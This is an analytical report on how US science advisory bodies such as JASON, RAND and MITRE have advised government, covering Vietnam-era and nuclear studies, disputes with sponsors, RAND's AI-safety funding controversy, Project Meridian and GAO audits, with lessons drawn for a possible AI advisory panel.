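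JASON may not have done this work. Freeman Dyson, one of its best-known members, said that it was done by JASON East, a separate group of scientists from around Boston who also studied the war that summer. Palladium credits JASON itself, but reports that McNamara flew to a house on Cape Cod to discuss the plan, which suggests that the eastern scientists were at least involved. Both groups probably contributed. JASON later faced considerable hostility over the barrier, which gave its members some reason to distance themselves from it, but Dyson may still be right.

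McNamara approved the barrier over the doubts of military leaders. He also moved faster than the scientists wanted, since they thought the system needed more study. The sensors proved unreliable, the Air Force disliked letting a computer operator tell it what to bomb, and the barrier did not close the trail.

The sensors were much more useful at Khe Sanh, a Marine base that about 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded in January 1968. The 5,000 Marines there used them to locate enemy forces and direct artillery and airstrikes. One Marine officer later told Congress that American casualties would have been twice as high without them, though this is one participant's estimate. This use was also quite different from the original one, because the Marines were defending one small area, which is far easier to cover than a long network of jungle paths.

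JASON's criticism of the bombing has held up better than its proposal for a barrier. McNamara used parts of a JASON report in a memo to President Lyndon Johnson, but the bombing continued until November 1968. The government quickly adopted the untested barrier, while the better-supported criticism, which implied ending a campaign already under way, had little effect for years.

### Nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia

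In March 1967, four JASON members, Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, finished a study of tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. Tactical nuclear weapons are relatively small and meant for use on or near a battlefield. The Pentagon had not asked for the study. Dyson had heard a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was close to President Johnson, remark at a party that it might be good to use a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the other side guessing.

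The study left out ethics and assessed only whether the weapons would help the United States win. It estimated the effects on likely targets and then considered what would happen if the other side got similar weapons. Palladium reports a calculation that making a strip of land too radioactive to cross would take thousands of bombs a year.

American forces were also better targets than their opponents. They lived on large bases, which an enemy might attack with a nuclear bomb in a truck, while the North Vietnamese and their allies were spread through the countryside. The study found that, in the worst case, nuclear attacks would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Wright later said the main finding was that the weapons would be of little use against a dispersed enemy but disastrous if the enemy copied the tactic. RAND and other groups had run war games with more optimistic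 results, so two respected sources of independent advice disagreed.

The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it is hard to say how much the study influenced this. Seymour Deitchman, who worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which then managed JASON, said that as far as he knew the talk of using them stopped after the study. Gordon MacDonald, the institute's executive vice president at the time, recalled that the study had a major effect on Johnson and McNamara.

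Deitchman's recollection cannot be entirely right. In February 1968, during the siege of Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, had a plan prepared to move nuclear weapons into South Vietnam in case he needed them. President Johnson ordered him to stop. The study may have helped persuade Johnson, but he had many other reasons to refuse, such as the risk of war with China or the Soviet Union.

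Weinberg later wrote that the conclusions "were pretty much what we expected from the beginning." He said he would not have helped write the report otherwise, for ethical reasons that the report left out.

The calculations could still have been correct despite his admission. Other people could check them, and RAND experts reportedly accepted that the report was credible. But an official reading it in 1967 would have taken it for a neutral technical study, unaware that at least one author would not have joined a study likely to favor the weapons. If the results had begun to support using the weapons, the authors might have looked harder for mistakes.

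Financial disclosure would not have revealed this kind of bias, because none of the four stood to make money from the answer. Advice on AI could be biased in the same way, since many experts already have strong opinions about how dangerous it is. Putting people who disagree on the same study would probably help more than asking them all to be neutral.

### Small nuclear tests and the test ban

In 1995 the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear testing and had not conducted a test since 1992. Some officials wanted the treaty to allow small explosions so that the weapons laboratories could keep checking the stockpile. The Energy Department asked JASON what the country could learn from such tests and whether it needed them.

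Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the study. Its authors included JASON members and experienced weapons designers from the laboratories. They reviewed what past tests had shown about each type of weapon, the problems that had appeared as the weapons aged, and what experiments at different explosive yields could add.

They concluded that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. They favored careful inspection of aging weapons, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and the ability to remake worn parts. A test with a yield of up to 500 tons of TNT, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's, could provide useful information about how a weapon begins to explode. But to maintain confidence over the long term, the laboratories would have to repeat such tests indefinitely, and a treaty that allowed this would not be a true ban. Much smaller tests would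 be less informative.

President Bill Clinton announced on August 11, 1995, about a week after the summary of JASON's study came out, that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed Clinton's administration to sign. It probably made the decision easier, but Clinton also had assurances from the laboratory directors and promised to pay for a large program to maintain the weapons. Several of his advisers had wanted a complete ban before JASON reported.

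The technical advice has held up well so far. For more than 25 years after the study, the heads of the laboratories assessed the weapons every year and did not find that a nuclear test was needed. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the surest way to find out whether an old weapon works is to explode it, and because some of the people making the assessments also ran the program meant to make tests unnecessary.

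JASON continued to study the subject, and Finkbeiner reports that one later study helped end a plan under President George W. Bush to develop a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Congress has sometimes withheld further funding from a stockpile program until JASON reviewed it.

This case is perhaps the most encouraging of the six for anyone who wants a similar panel on AI. The people who knew most about the weapons worked for laboratories with an interest in the answer, and JASON worked with some of them. But the government owned the weapons and the records of more than a thousand tests, so it could show the panel all the evidence it needed. The government does not own frontier models, so a panel on AI would have to get much of its evidence from the companies that do.

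### The "Havana syndrome" illnesses

From late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba reported headaches, dizziness, hearing problems and trouble thinking. Many had heard a strange, piercing sound when the symptoms began, and some officials suspected a secret weapon. The State Department asked JASON to study the sounds and whether their source could have caused the injuries.

In 2018, JASON compared recordings from Cuba with possible natural and artificial sources. It concluded that the sounds in at least eight of the first 21 incidents most likely came from insects, and that the best match was the call of a particular cricket. It also found that no plausible single source of energy could have produced both the recorded sounds and the reported medical effects, and judged microwaves or ultrasound highly unlikely. It did not claim to know what had made people ill, but thought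 psychological effects might partly explain the illnesses.

The State Department kept the study secret until 2021, when it released a redacted version after a journalist's Freedom of Information Act request. By then, two biologists working independently had identified the same cricket in a public recording. A National Academies panel, also working for the State Department, had concluded in 2020 that pulsed radio waves were the most plausible explanation for some of the cases. The public saw that report first, and for months it was the most prominent scientific account of the illnesses.

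In 2021 JASON examined a larger set of reported incidents from around the world and again found no compelling evidence that anyone had used radio waves or another form of directed energy to attack people. Congress passed a law that year to compensate employees with brain injuries, before there was agreement about the cause.

Most, but not all, later official findings supported JASON. In February 2022 a panel of experts working for the intelligence agencies found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some cases. In March 2023 the agencies reported that most of them thought it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. A 2024 National Institutes of Health study found no significant differences between brain scans of affected employees and those of healthy people.

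In January 2025 two of the seven agencies moved somewhat toward the weapon theory. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a weapon against a small number of people. The other saw a similar chance that a foreign actor had developed one, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported cases. The remaining five agencies did not change their view.

JASON's finding about the crickets looks solid. Its broader doubts about a weapon agree with what most of the agencies concluded, but scientists can't learn what a foreign intelligence service did from physics alone, and a silent energy source would not appear in the recordings. JASON did best on the narrow question about the sounds, but its answer was bound to seem incomplete to people who hoped for an explanation of the illnesses.

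### The limits of case histories

These six studies are well known partly because they were important or controversial, so they are a poor sample of the advisers' usual work. Vick and Ashby found 264 RAND reports from 1951 to 2020 on attacking and defending air bases. Of these, 31 from the 1950s dealt with protecting the strategic force. Historians mostly remember Wohlstetter's. Many of the others may have been sensible reports that changed little, or mistaken ones that nobody had reason to revisit.

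JASON's record is harder to sample because so many of its reports are secret and it does not formally track what happens to them. Its members suspect they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would not have worked, but outsiders cannot check this. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that the group was objective and often arrogant, and gave her hypothetical examples of its influence. She found one real case, in which the Pentagon ended an Army electric gun program after JASON concluded that the gun could not be made small enough for a tank.

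The secret studies could be better or worse than the public ones. Agencies may hide reports that embarrass them, including good advice they ignored and bad advice they followed.

Much of the evidence also comes from the organizations themselves. Lincoln Laboratory wrote its own account of SAGE, MITRE paid for Murphy's, and RAND published the main retrospective on its basing study. These histories include criticism, and their authors had access to people and documents that outsiders might not have had. But people who spent years on a project tend to think it mattered.

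People can also misremember what the advice was. In a 1996 collection of essays marking fifty years of RAND's work with the Air Force, the RAND analyst Carl Builder recalled that the basing study's solution would have made the Air Force rely more on long-range bombers and aerial tankers. But in the 1954 report, RAND had preferred ground refueling and called for somewhat fewer tankers than the Air Force was planning. Builder's version is closer to what the Air Force eventually did, and it makes RAND's advice look more influential than it was.

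Even an accurate account cannot show what officials would have decided without the advice. McNamara already doubted the bombing when he cited JASON, and Clinton had other support for a test ban. Officials may also ask for a study because they expect it to support what they want to do, and then describe it as the reason they acted.

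## Disputes over who controls the advisers and who pays them

An administration can usually ignore advice it dislikes, as Lyndon Johnson's did for years with JASON's criticism of the bombing of North Vietnam. It can also pressure the advisers by choosing who they are or by ending their contract. JASON has lost its main contract twice since 2000. RAND has had trouble over a donor's money, and MITRE over sudden government cuts.

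### DARPA's three candidates

For about forty years JASON's contract was with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for early work on military technology. Late in 2001 DARPA told JASON to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because its members decided the three did not meet the group's standards. DARPA then canceled the contract, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

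DARPA had strong leverage over JASON. Its own agreement with the group was worth $1.5 million, less than half of JASON's budget, but Finkbeiner explains that the other agencies' money also reached JASON through DARPA. Nautilus' *Essentially Annihilated* puts that other money at $2.25 million a year. JASON could not collect it without DARPA, even though the other agencies had no quarrel with the group.

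DARPA would not discuss the membership dispute, but its spokesperson said that JASON had too many physicists and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, called this nonsense, because the group had been adding biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers for years. Still, half the members were physicists nine years later, so the complaint had some basis. Several members thought DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. A panel on AI could easily have the same argument with its sponsor, and the sponsor might have a better case, since some company executives would know more about frontier models than most professors.

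JASON's supporters in Congress protested, and Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey wrote to senior colleagues that letting the Defense Department choose members would compromise the group's objectivity. In the letter, which appears in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), he also warned that JASON needed a decision by April 1 to hold its spring meeting.

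Finkbeiner gives more of the credit to a flurry of calls and emails inside the Pentagon. The Secretary of Defense's office asked the research office directly above DARPA whether it made sense to keep JASON, and the research office decided it did. On May 10 JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with that office, as Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported. JASON had about 15 studies to work on and planned to meet in La Jolla that summer as usual.

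JASON did not admit the three candidates, and it doesn't seem to have softened its advice afterward. Within a few years, under the same president, one of its studies helped end the plan for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Finkbeiner concludes that a government wanting disinterested advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". That seems right, though leaving a sponsor is easier for people with university salaries, and JASON had to find its new sponsor within the same department.

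### The cancellation of 2019

In 2011 JASON's position seemed secure to Finkbeiner. On March 28, 2019, three days before the group's five-year contract ended, the Pentagon wrote to MITRE that it was canceling the competition for a new contract. The letter, quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019), said the research office now needed only one study, so a contract for many "does not make economic sense at this time." Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, ran that office, the successor to the one that had rescued JASON from DARPA.

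The old contract set general terms under which the Pentagon and other agencies ordered about 15 studies a year. If the Pentagon instead contracted for a single study, the other agencies would have no contract to use. One person familiar with the program told Defense One that JASON could not operate on one study. This weakness had gone unfixed since the dispute with DARPA exposed it 17 years earlier.

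The Pentagon's reasoning makes some sense for one office, which doesn't need a contract for unlimited studies if it needs only one. But the letter did not explain why the office's needs had shrunk while the Pentagon was asking for $9 billion more for research and engineering. The savings would also have been tiny. Congress later set aside $3 million for JASON's overhead, compared with a research and engineering request of $104 billion.

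The Pentagon told Defense News that it still wanted independent technical advice and might order a study of electronic warfare, although other contractors could compete for it. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) also noted that the Navy had recently ended its own research advisory committee. This is suggestive, but no particular JASON report has emerged as the cause.

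Some former officials thought the loss was being exaggerated. One former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across only one JASON study in over a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality." Loren DeJonge Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, thought cutting off scientific expertise was a problem but wanted to know who had used JASON's studies and whether they had helped. This was a fair question, but it was hard to answer because JASON's record was mostly secret.

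The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had been planning to order two or three studies from JASON. On April 25, five days before JASON's remaining money ran out, the NNSA's head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, offered the group an eight-month contract starting on June 1, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The group could then look for a permanent sponsor.

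JASON had given nuclear weapons officials a lot of unwelcome advice, so it is a good sign that their agency took over as sponsor. The agency also had a practical reason to do so, since Congress sometimes insisted on a JASON review before funding its programs. Having several sponsors did not prevent the cancellation, but it meant that one of them had a motive to take over.

### The instruction from Congress

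On May 3, 2019, members of both parties in the House and Senate asked the acting Secretary of Defense to find JASON a long-term sponsor. They suggested the research office, the Pentagon's acquisition office or the NNSA. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that it was worth forcing an uninterested research office to remain the sponsor.

Congress then directed the Defense Department to use JASON "on an ongoing basis" for questions of science, technology and national security, including ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats," which would easily cover AI. But the department asked for no money for JASON in fiscal 2021, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The House added $3 million for overhead, and the annual defense bill authorized the money.

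Congress had made it harder for the Pentagon to abandon JASON, but it could not make officials want the group's advice. An agency can obey an instruction like this by ordering a few uncontroversial studies. A law creating an AI panel would probably need to give the panel its own budget and name some questions it must answer.

JASON kept working after 2019. In the fall of 2020 it published a study for the National Science Foundation on how satellites interfere with astronomy, and another for the Census Bureau on using data without exposing it. In 2021 it repeated its doubts that a weapon was involved in the "Havana syndrome" cases. None of these studies was about a Pentagon program. If JASON became more cautious about the Pentagon's own projects during this period, the evidence would mostly be in classified reports.

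### The search for a manager in 2026

In February 2021, MITRE won the next contract to manage JASON. It was the only bidder, according to HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract records. The contract allowed up to $47 million in orders for management and studies. By March 2026, agencies had used 98 percent of that amount, and the Pentagon had extended the deadline for new orders from March 31 to August 27.

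JASON's members choose one another, but the Pentagon chooses the organization that handles their logistics, paperwork and money. Its search for a new manager gave organizations until June 4 to respond. The manager also prepares the proposals for studies, according to HigherGov. A manager that wanted to please the Pentagon could cause a good deal of trouble for the group, though there is no public sign that MITRE has done so.

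August 27 was the deadline for placing new orders under MITRE's old contract. A separate one-year order, worth up to $7 million, allows MITRE to manage JASON until February 28, 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new manager by early December. Unless it extended the deadline again, JASON could finish the studies agencies had already ordered but could not accept new ones under the old contract.

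Nothing suggests that this delay comes from a dispute like those of 2002 and 2019, and government competitions often run late. But JASON once again depends on a single Pentagon contract with only a few months left, despite all its other sponsors and the instruction from Congress.

### RAND's donor and the House letter

RAND's difficulty over AI came from private money. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker considered advanced AI a possible cause of catastrophe, and Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. RAND could take the money because the limits on its federal centers do not cover RAND's other work.

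RAND also had a more direct tie to Anthropic through its president, Jason Matheny, who until December 2023 was a trustee of the body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic says he stepped down to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the new AI Safety Institute, to work out how to test AI models for safety. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND had an important advisory role in shaping the order. Press reports then named RAND as a likely recipient of a NIST research grant. If both reports were correct, RAND had advised on a program that might pay it.

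Organizations that help an agency plan research fairly often carry it out too, because the same experts can often do both. This is still a conflict of interest, and it looked worse in RAND's case because RAND had received gifts from a donor with strong views on the subject.

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research. They mostly criticized the quality of the field, calling its findings "often self-referential" and complaining that they had not improved through criticism from experts (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They also said that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. The members warned that good tests for successive generations of models could take years to develop, and they urged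 NIST not to rush. They wanted it to award money openly and hold recipients to the same standards as other federally funded scientists.

Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* adds that the members worried about invalid methods of evaluating models and about research that companies kept secret. Neither account of the letter mentions RAND or its donors.

The text of the congressional letter did not name an intended recipient. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023) attributed the claim that RAND would receive the grant to two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. They may well have been right, but the specialist's employer probably had its own interest in who would test its models. The article also noted that the letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and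 biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

RAND's spokeswoman, Erin Dick, replied that the committee had misrepresented the report. She said it had gone through the same quality checks as every RAND report, including peer review, and that the studies it cited had also been peer reviewed. RAND did not answer the question about a partnership with NIST.

The committee and RAND may have meant different things by peer review. RAND organizes the reviews of its own reports, whereas journal editors decide whether to publish other people's work. RAND's reviewers could be as strict as a journal's, but outsiders have more reason to trust a review that the author's employer does not run.

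None of this is evidence that a donor changed a finding. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which the AI models of the time gave no significant help to people planning a biological attack, a result that a donor hoping for alarming findings would not have wanted. A donor's influence on the choice of subjects is harder to rule out. If a foundation pays for studies of AI and biosecurity, RAND will produce more of them, and officials will hear more about those risks than about others, even if every study is honest.

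RAND does not seem to have lost the Pentagon's support over its part in Biden's executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon gave RAND's National Defense Research Institute a task order worth up to $452.5 million. The contract behind it could reach $985.6 million. A 2021 award was worth up to $417 million over five years. The Pentagon committed no money when it made the 2026 award. Even so, the 2023 gifts were small compared with RAND's federal work as a whole, although they may have paid for a large share of its AI research.

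### MITRE's lost contracts

In the spring of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, canceled MITRE contracts worth more than $28 million. MITRE said it would lay off 442 people in Virginia.

Then, on April 15, MITRE warned that its contract to run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list would lapse the next day. Security teams around the world rely on the list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number so that a company issuing a fix and a hospital installing it know they mean the same flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which pays for the list, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Several members of the list's board announced a new foundation because they thought relying on one government sponsor was too risky for a worldwide service.

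There is no sign that the administration was punishing MITRE for its advice. The FFRDC rules on steady support gave MITRE little protection, because a new administration can decide that an agency's needs have changed. An adviser can lose work this way no matter how carefully it tries to please its sponsor.

The canceled contracts were worth a little over 1 percent of what MITRE's six centers spent on research and development in fiscal 2025. Other agencies kept buying from MITRE. The largest award in the table, reported in EnvZone's *$583.9M Air Force Contract to MITRE for Federally Funded R&D Center Operations* (2025), came less than four months after the scare over the vulnerability list.

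| Date | Agency | Work | Maximum value ($ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Air Force | Running the National Security Engineering Center | 583.9 | EnvZone |
| March 2026 | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Strategic advice | 9.9 | HigherGov |
| July 2026 | Veterans Affairs | Support for new electronic health records | 17.1 | HigherGov |
| July 2026 | Homeland Security | Trial system for maritime communications | 2.4 | HigherGov |

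The agencies made all four awards without competition, in at least two cases because they believed only MITRE could do the work. Being hard to replace probably protected MITRE more than any rule about independence did. Having many sponsors also helped, since no single cancellation could ruin it. But those sponsors all answer to the same president, so a White House that wanted to punish MITRE could press every agency at once, which DARPA could not do to JASON.

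### Project Meridian

MITRE's newest large assignment also raises the question of who controls the advisers. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the military will need. He named three people to lead it: Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI; Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. One of MITRE's centers manages the project and will write the final report, due January 28, 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026).

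Of the 21 members of the Pentagon's Project Meridian Advisory Committee, 19 work in the private sector. *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee* (Obis, 2026) reported that SpaceX received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026 alone and that Anduril has secured about $25 billion. DARPA had wanted to add three people to JASON, a group of about fifty academics, whereas Meridian's sponsor chose the leaders from the start, and MITRE agreed to manage the work.

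Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), sued the Pentagon on November 2. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the panel is an advisory committee under federal law and therefore needs a charter, open meetings and records, and a fair balance of members. It also objects that no member is there to weigh the dangers of relying on AI in war. POGO had asked for a seat on the panel and received no answer, so it has an interest of its own. On November 16 the groups asked the court to halt the project and make the Pentagon preserve its records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*.

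Before the lawsuit, a Pentagon spokesperson told National Public Radio that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and that it applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. POGO's general counsel, Scott Amey, thinks the Pentagon is trying to present the panel as an ordinary contractor's study, a description he says does not fit Hegseth's memo.

If the Pentagon's description is accurate, MITRE's staff can reject what Musk and Luckey propose, but they would have to be willing to do so in a report for the department that sponsors MITRE's largest center. The Pentagon has not said whether Musk and Luckey are contractors or special government employees, who are temporary officials. The criminal law on financial conflicts of interest would apply to them only if they are special government employees.

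## What auditors and review boards have found

Audits cover more of the ordinary work of FFRDCs than the famous studies and public quarrels do, which are a small part of what the centers do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has examined the centers many times. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) reported significant distrust of how the Defense Department used its centers and asked whether the department did enough to protect their objectivity. Other reviewers have asked whether the centers should be given the work at all. These reviews do not cover JASON, which is not an FFRDC.

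### Conflict-of-interest policies

GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) looked at the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers. RAND runs three of them, and the other two are the Center for Naval Analyses and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All five had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the department's rules, with RAND's three centers sharing one policy.

The Defense Department's rules go further than Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A Pentagon instruction requires the organizations that run its centers to screen employees for conflicts, make them disclose financial and other outside interests, and report any conflict to the sponsor as soon as they identify it. If an engineer at a defense center owned shares in an AI developer, the organization would therefore have to check for a conflict and report any it found. But the instruction does not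 bind other departments, and GAO found in 2008 that some agencies had no specific requirements on personal conflicts of interest. A Commerce Department center for AI would need to write its own rules.

The centers gave GAO some examples of how they handle conflicts of interest. A RAND employee who inherited stock in the middle of a project sold it. RAND took another employee off a project because the employee's spouse did commercial work in the same area. The Institute for Defense Analyses uses software to check staff at the start of each project, and the institute can waive a conflict if the person's holding in a company is worth less than $15,000. That limit may suit someone with a few shares in an aircraft manufacturer, but someone who had spent two years at a leading AI company would probably hold far more.

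GAO read the policies and interviewed officials and the centers' representatives. This is good evidence that the centers have sensible procedures, but it does not show how many conflicts those procedures miss. Pentagon officials told GAO that a sponsor's partial control over a center's business affairs helps limit conflicts of interest. It probably does, but it also makes the center more dependent on the sponsor.

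Centers are supposed to get special access to data because they are free from conflicts of interest, but a 2020 GAO review suggests that this access can be slow to get. GAO examined a Pentagon pilot program meant to spare centers from asking hundreds of contractors for permission to see their sensitive data. Six centers had enrolled 33 projects by September 2019, and 11 of those had since been removed. An AI center with good policies might likewise still have to negotiate access with each developer.

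### What the Pentagon knows about its centers

GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) covered all ten defense centers, which received about $2.6 billion from the Defense Department in fiscal 2021. The department's research and engineering office, which canceled the competition for JASON's contract in 2019, oversees the program. The office gets yearly figures on each center's funding and staff-years, but it isn't guaranteed yearly information on how well the centers perform. Between the five-year reviews, it depends on what the sponsors choose to share.

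When the office asked sponsors for their spending on individual projects, partly to find duplicate work, several sent less detailed figures in the old format. The department agreed with GAO that the policy should change. According to GAO, the revision was still under review in June 2025.

Better reporting would help only if sponsors knew how effective their centers were. Sponsors of six centers told GAO that they struggled to measure this, partly because a study's effects can take years to appear. They relied instead on surveys of the officials who had ordered the work, or on how often a center's technology passed to other users. The Army was developing a better measure for RAND's Arroyo Center. It would be based on whether a study led to a workable plan and helped leaders make a decision, though a mistaken study that leaders acted on could meet both criteria.

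GAO also looked at how sponsors justified renewing contracts without competition. The Navy's contractor found 1,645 possible alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses and narrowed them to 21. The Navy concluded that all 21 had the right skills in their own areas but none had every skill it needed. Requiring one organization to have every skill favors the existing center, and the Navy could in principle have divided the work. The sponsor of the Software Engineering Institute, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, asked 91 officials who used it whether they had looked elsewhere. Some had searched the internet or contacted other providers and reported no feasible alternative. GAO confirmed that the sponsors had done the required analysis, but not that their conclusions were right.

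The five-year reviews also contain success stories, but the centers may choose them. The Air Force's 2015 review of RAND's Project Air Force described 28 of the 207 projects completed over about five years. The Air Force estimated that one of the 28 had helped it save up to $300 million a year on aircraft maintenance. An Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples. They don't show whether the other 179 projects were useful or correct.

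In 2019 neither the Defense Department nor the centers' sponsors tracked whether anyone carried out the study centers' recommendations, though Project Air Force had begun tracking its own in 2015. Some officials objected, correctly, that a study can be valuable without recommending anything, for instance by setting out several options. A list of what happened after each study would still be more informative than 28 chosen examples.

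### Homeland Security's surveys

The Department of Homeland Security has similar problems with the two centers that RAND and MITRE run for it. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) examined 118 of the 732 orders the department placed with them over about nine years.

GAO found that the department's science office could miss duplicated work when it reviews proposed projects for overlap. Five parts of the department have their own research budgets and do not have to tell the office what they fund. Those budgets make up about a fifth of the department's research. GAO did not report that the centers had actually repeated other people's work.

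The other main finding was that fewer officials have been answering the surveys given at the end of each project. The office that manages the centers relies entirely on these surveys for its yearly assessments.

| Fiscal year | MITRE's center: surveys answered | RAND's center: surveys answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34 of 46 | 32 of 32 |
| 2020 | 47 of 76 | 19 of 29 |
| 2021 | 35 of 42 | 18 of 31 |
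| 2022 | 44 of 58 | 17 of 27 |
| 2023 (to February 2024) | 23 of 50 | 25 of 54 |

Federal guidelines suggest that an agency plan to check for bias if it expects fewer than 80 percent of people to respond. Only two of these ten results had a response rate that high. The officials who did not answer may have been busy or unhappy with the work. The managing office told GAO that its staff knew from experience why people failed to respond, but it had not checked whether the missing answers would have changed the results. It had also stopped thoroughly analyzing the written comments, which were the best evidence of why a project scored badly.

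Officials also rate a center's "objectivity and independence", one of 11 qualities in the survey, even when the center has just given them an unwelcome finding.

GAO also interviewed 17 officials who had managed projects, and only one had discussed with the managing office how his agency used the results. The office received many examples of successful projects, often from the centers, but far fewer of failed ones. GAO suggested looking at some completed projects chosen at random.

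The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in its latest update, with information up to January 2026. That month the department awarded a contract that requires one of the centers to check, if possible, whether proposed projects are redundant. GAO did not think this was enough, because the science office still did not have to review everything. The contract also relies on a center to find reasons to turn down its own work.

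### The case for more competition

Industry has long complained that agencies give the centers work that private firms could do. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, took up this complaint in the 1990s. Its task force heard from all 11 of the department's centers at the time and visited several. *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Federally Funded Research* (England, 1997) agreed that the centers' work was good but argued that much of it was no longer special. For example, there was no commercial space industry when the government created a center to advise on space systems in 1960, but there was a large one by the 1990s.

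The task force thought that centers without competitors had too little reason to keep up with new technology. It worried most about software and communications, where private companies were moving fast. This concern is probably its most relevant argument for AI. The task force wanted the department to limit each center to work that only an FFRDC could do, open the rest to bids, and close any center that became too small to be useful. These recommendations applied mainly to the study and systems engineering centers, not the laboratories.

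The task force's recommendations went further than its evidence supported. It based its conclusion on the known abilities of commercial firms such as IBM and did not compare a firm's advice with a center's on the same question. England's covering memo said the system "does not provide" the best service at the most reasonable cost, while the summary said only that it "may not".

Both sides also had interests to protect. Washington Technology (1997) described England as an industry official and reported that the findings could help Science Applications International Corporation, a large contractor, revive its attempt to buy the Aerospace Corporation, the parent of the space center. The contractor had announced a merger with Aerospace the previous August, but Pentagon officials blocked it. Senior officials who used the centers objected so strongly to the report that the board's chairman attached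 the Pentagon's response to it. These officials were used to a convenient arrangement, since a 1994 inspector general's report had found that sponsors justified giving work to the centers partly because it was quick and easy.

Gallo recounts a 2012 argument by the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors. The council said that agencies had once preferred FFRDCs for systems engineering because private firms had conflicts of interest, but that a 2009 law on buying weapons had led to a sizable number of firms without such conflicts. It considered these firms at least as capable as the FFRDCs. The council's members would gain if agencies shifted this work to private firms, though it conceded that FFRDCs had laboratories and test facilities that contractors lacked.

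In 2016, the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory committee of business leaders, agreed that companies could by then supply most of the technical services that once came only from FFRDCs. But it saw sound reasons to keep some work in the centers, including contractors' potential conflicts of interest, the need for access to companies' confidential information, and the centers' long experience, which a new contractor would lack.

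The Defense Business Board seems to have the stronger argument. A private firm can be free of conflicts on a particular job, but it cannot easily match an FFRDC's promise not to compete with the companies whose data it sees. Still, these reasons support using an FFRDC only for jobs that need confidential data or long experience. An agency that wants a survey of published AI research could just as well ask for bids.

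### The complaint about too much supervision

Critics of the Energy Department think that it supervises its laboratories too closely. In 2013 three think tanks with quite different politics (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation) made this case in a joint report. Gallo quotes their complaint that officials approved in advance, and then checked again, decisions that research teams and laboratory managers should have made. Hundreds of department employees worked in offices at the laboratories. The think tanks argued that this caused delays, added costs and removed much of the flexibility that the government had created FFRDCs to provide.

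They wanted the department to give each laboratory more freedom and punish the ones that misused it, by replacing the contractor if necessary. They did not want one laboratory's mistake to lead to new rules for all of them. A federal commission on the laboratories discussed similar ideas in 2015, including the need to rebuild trust between the laboratories and the department.

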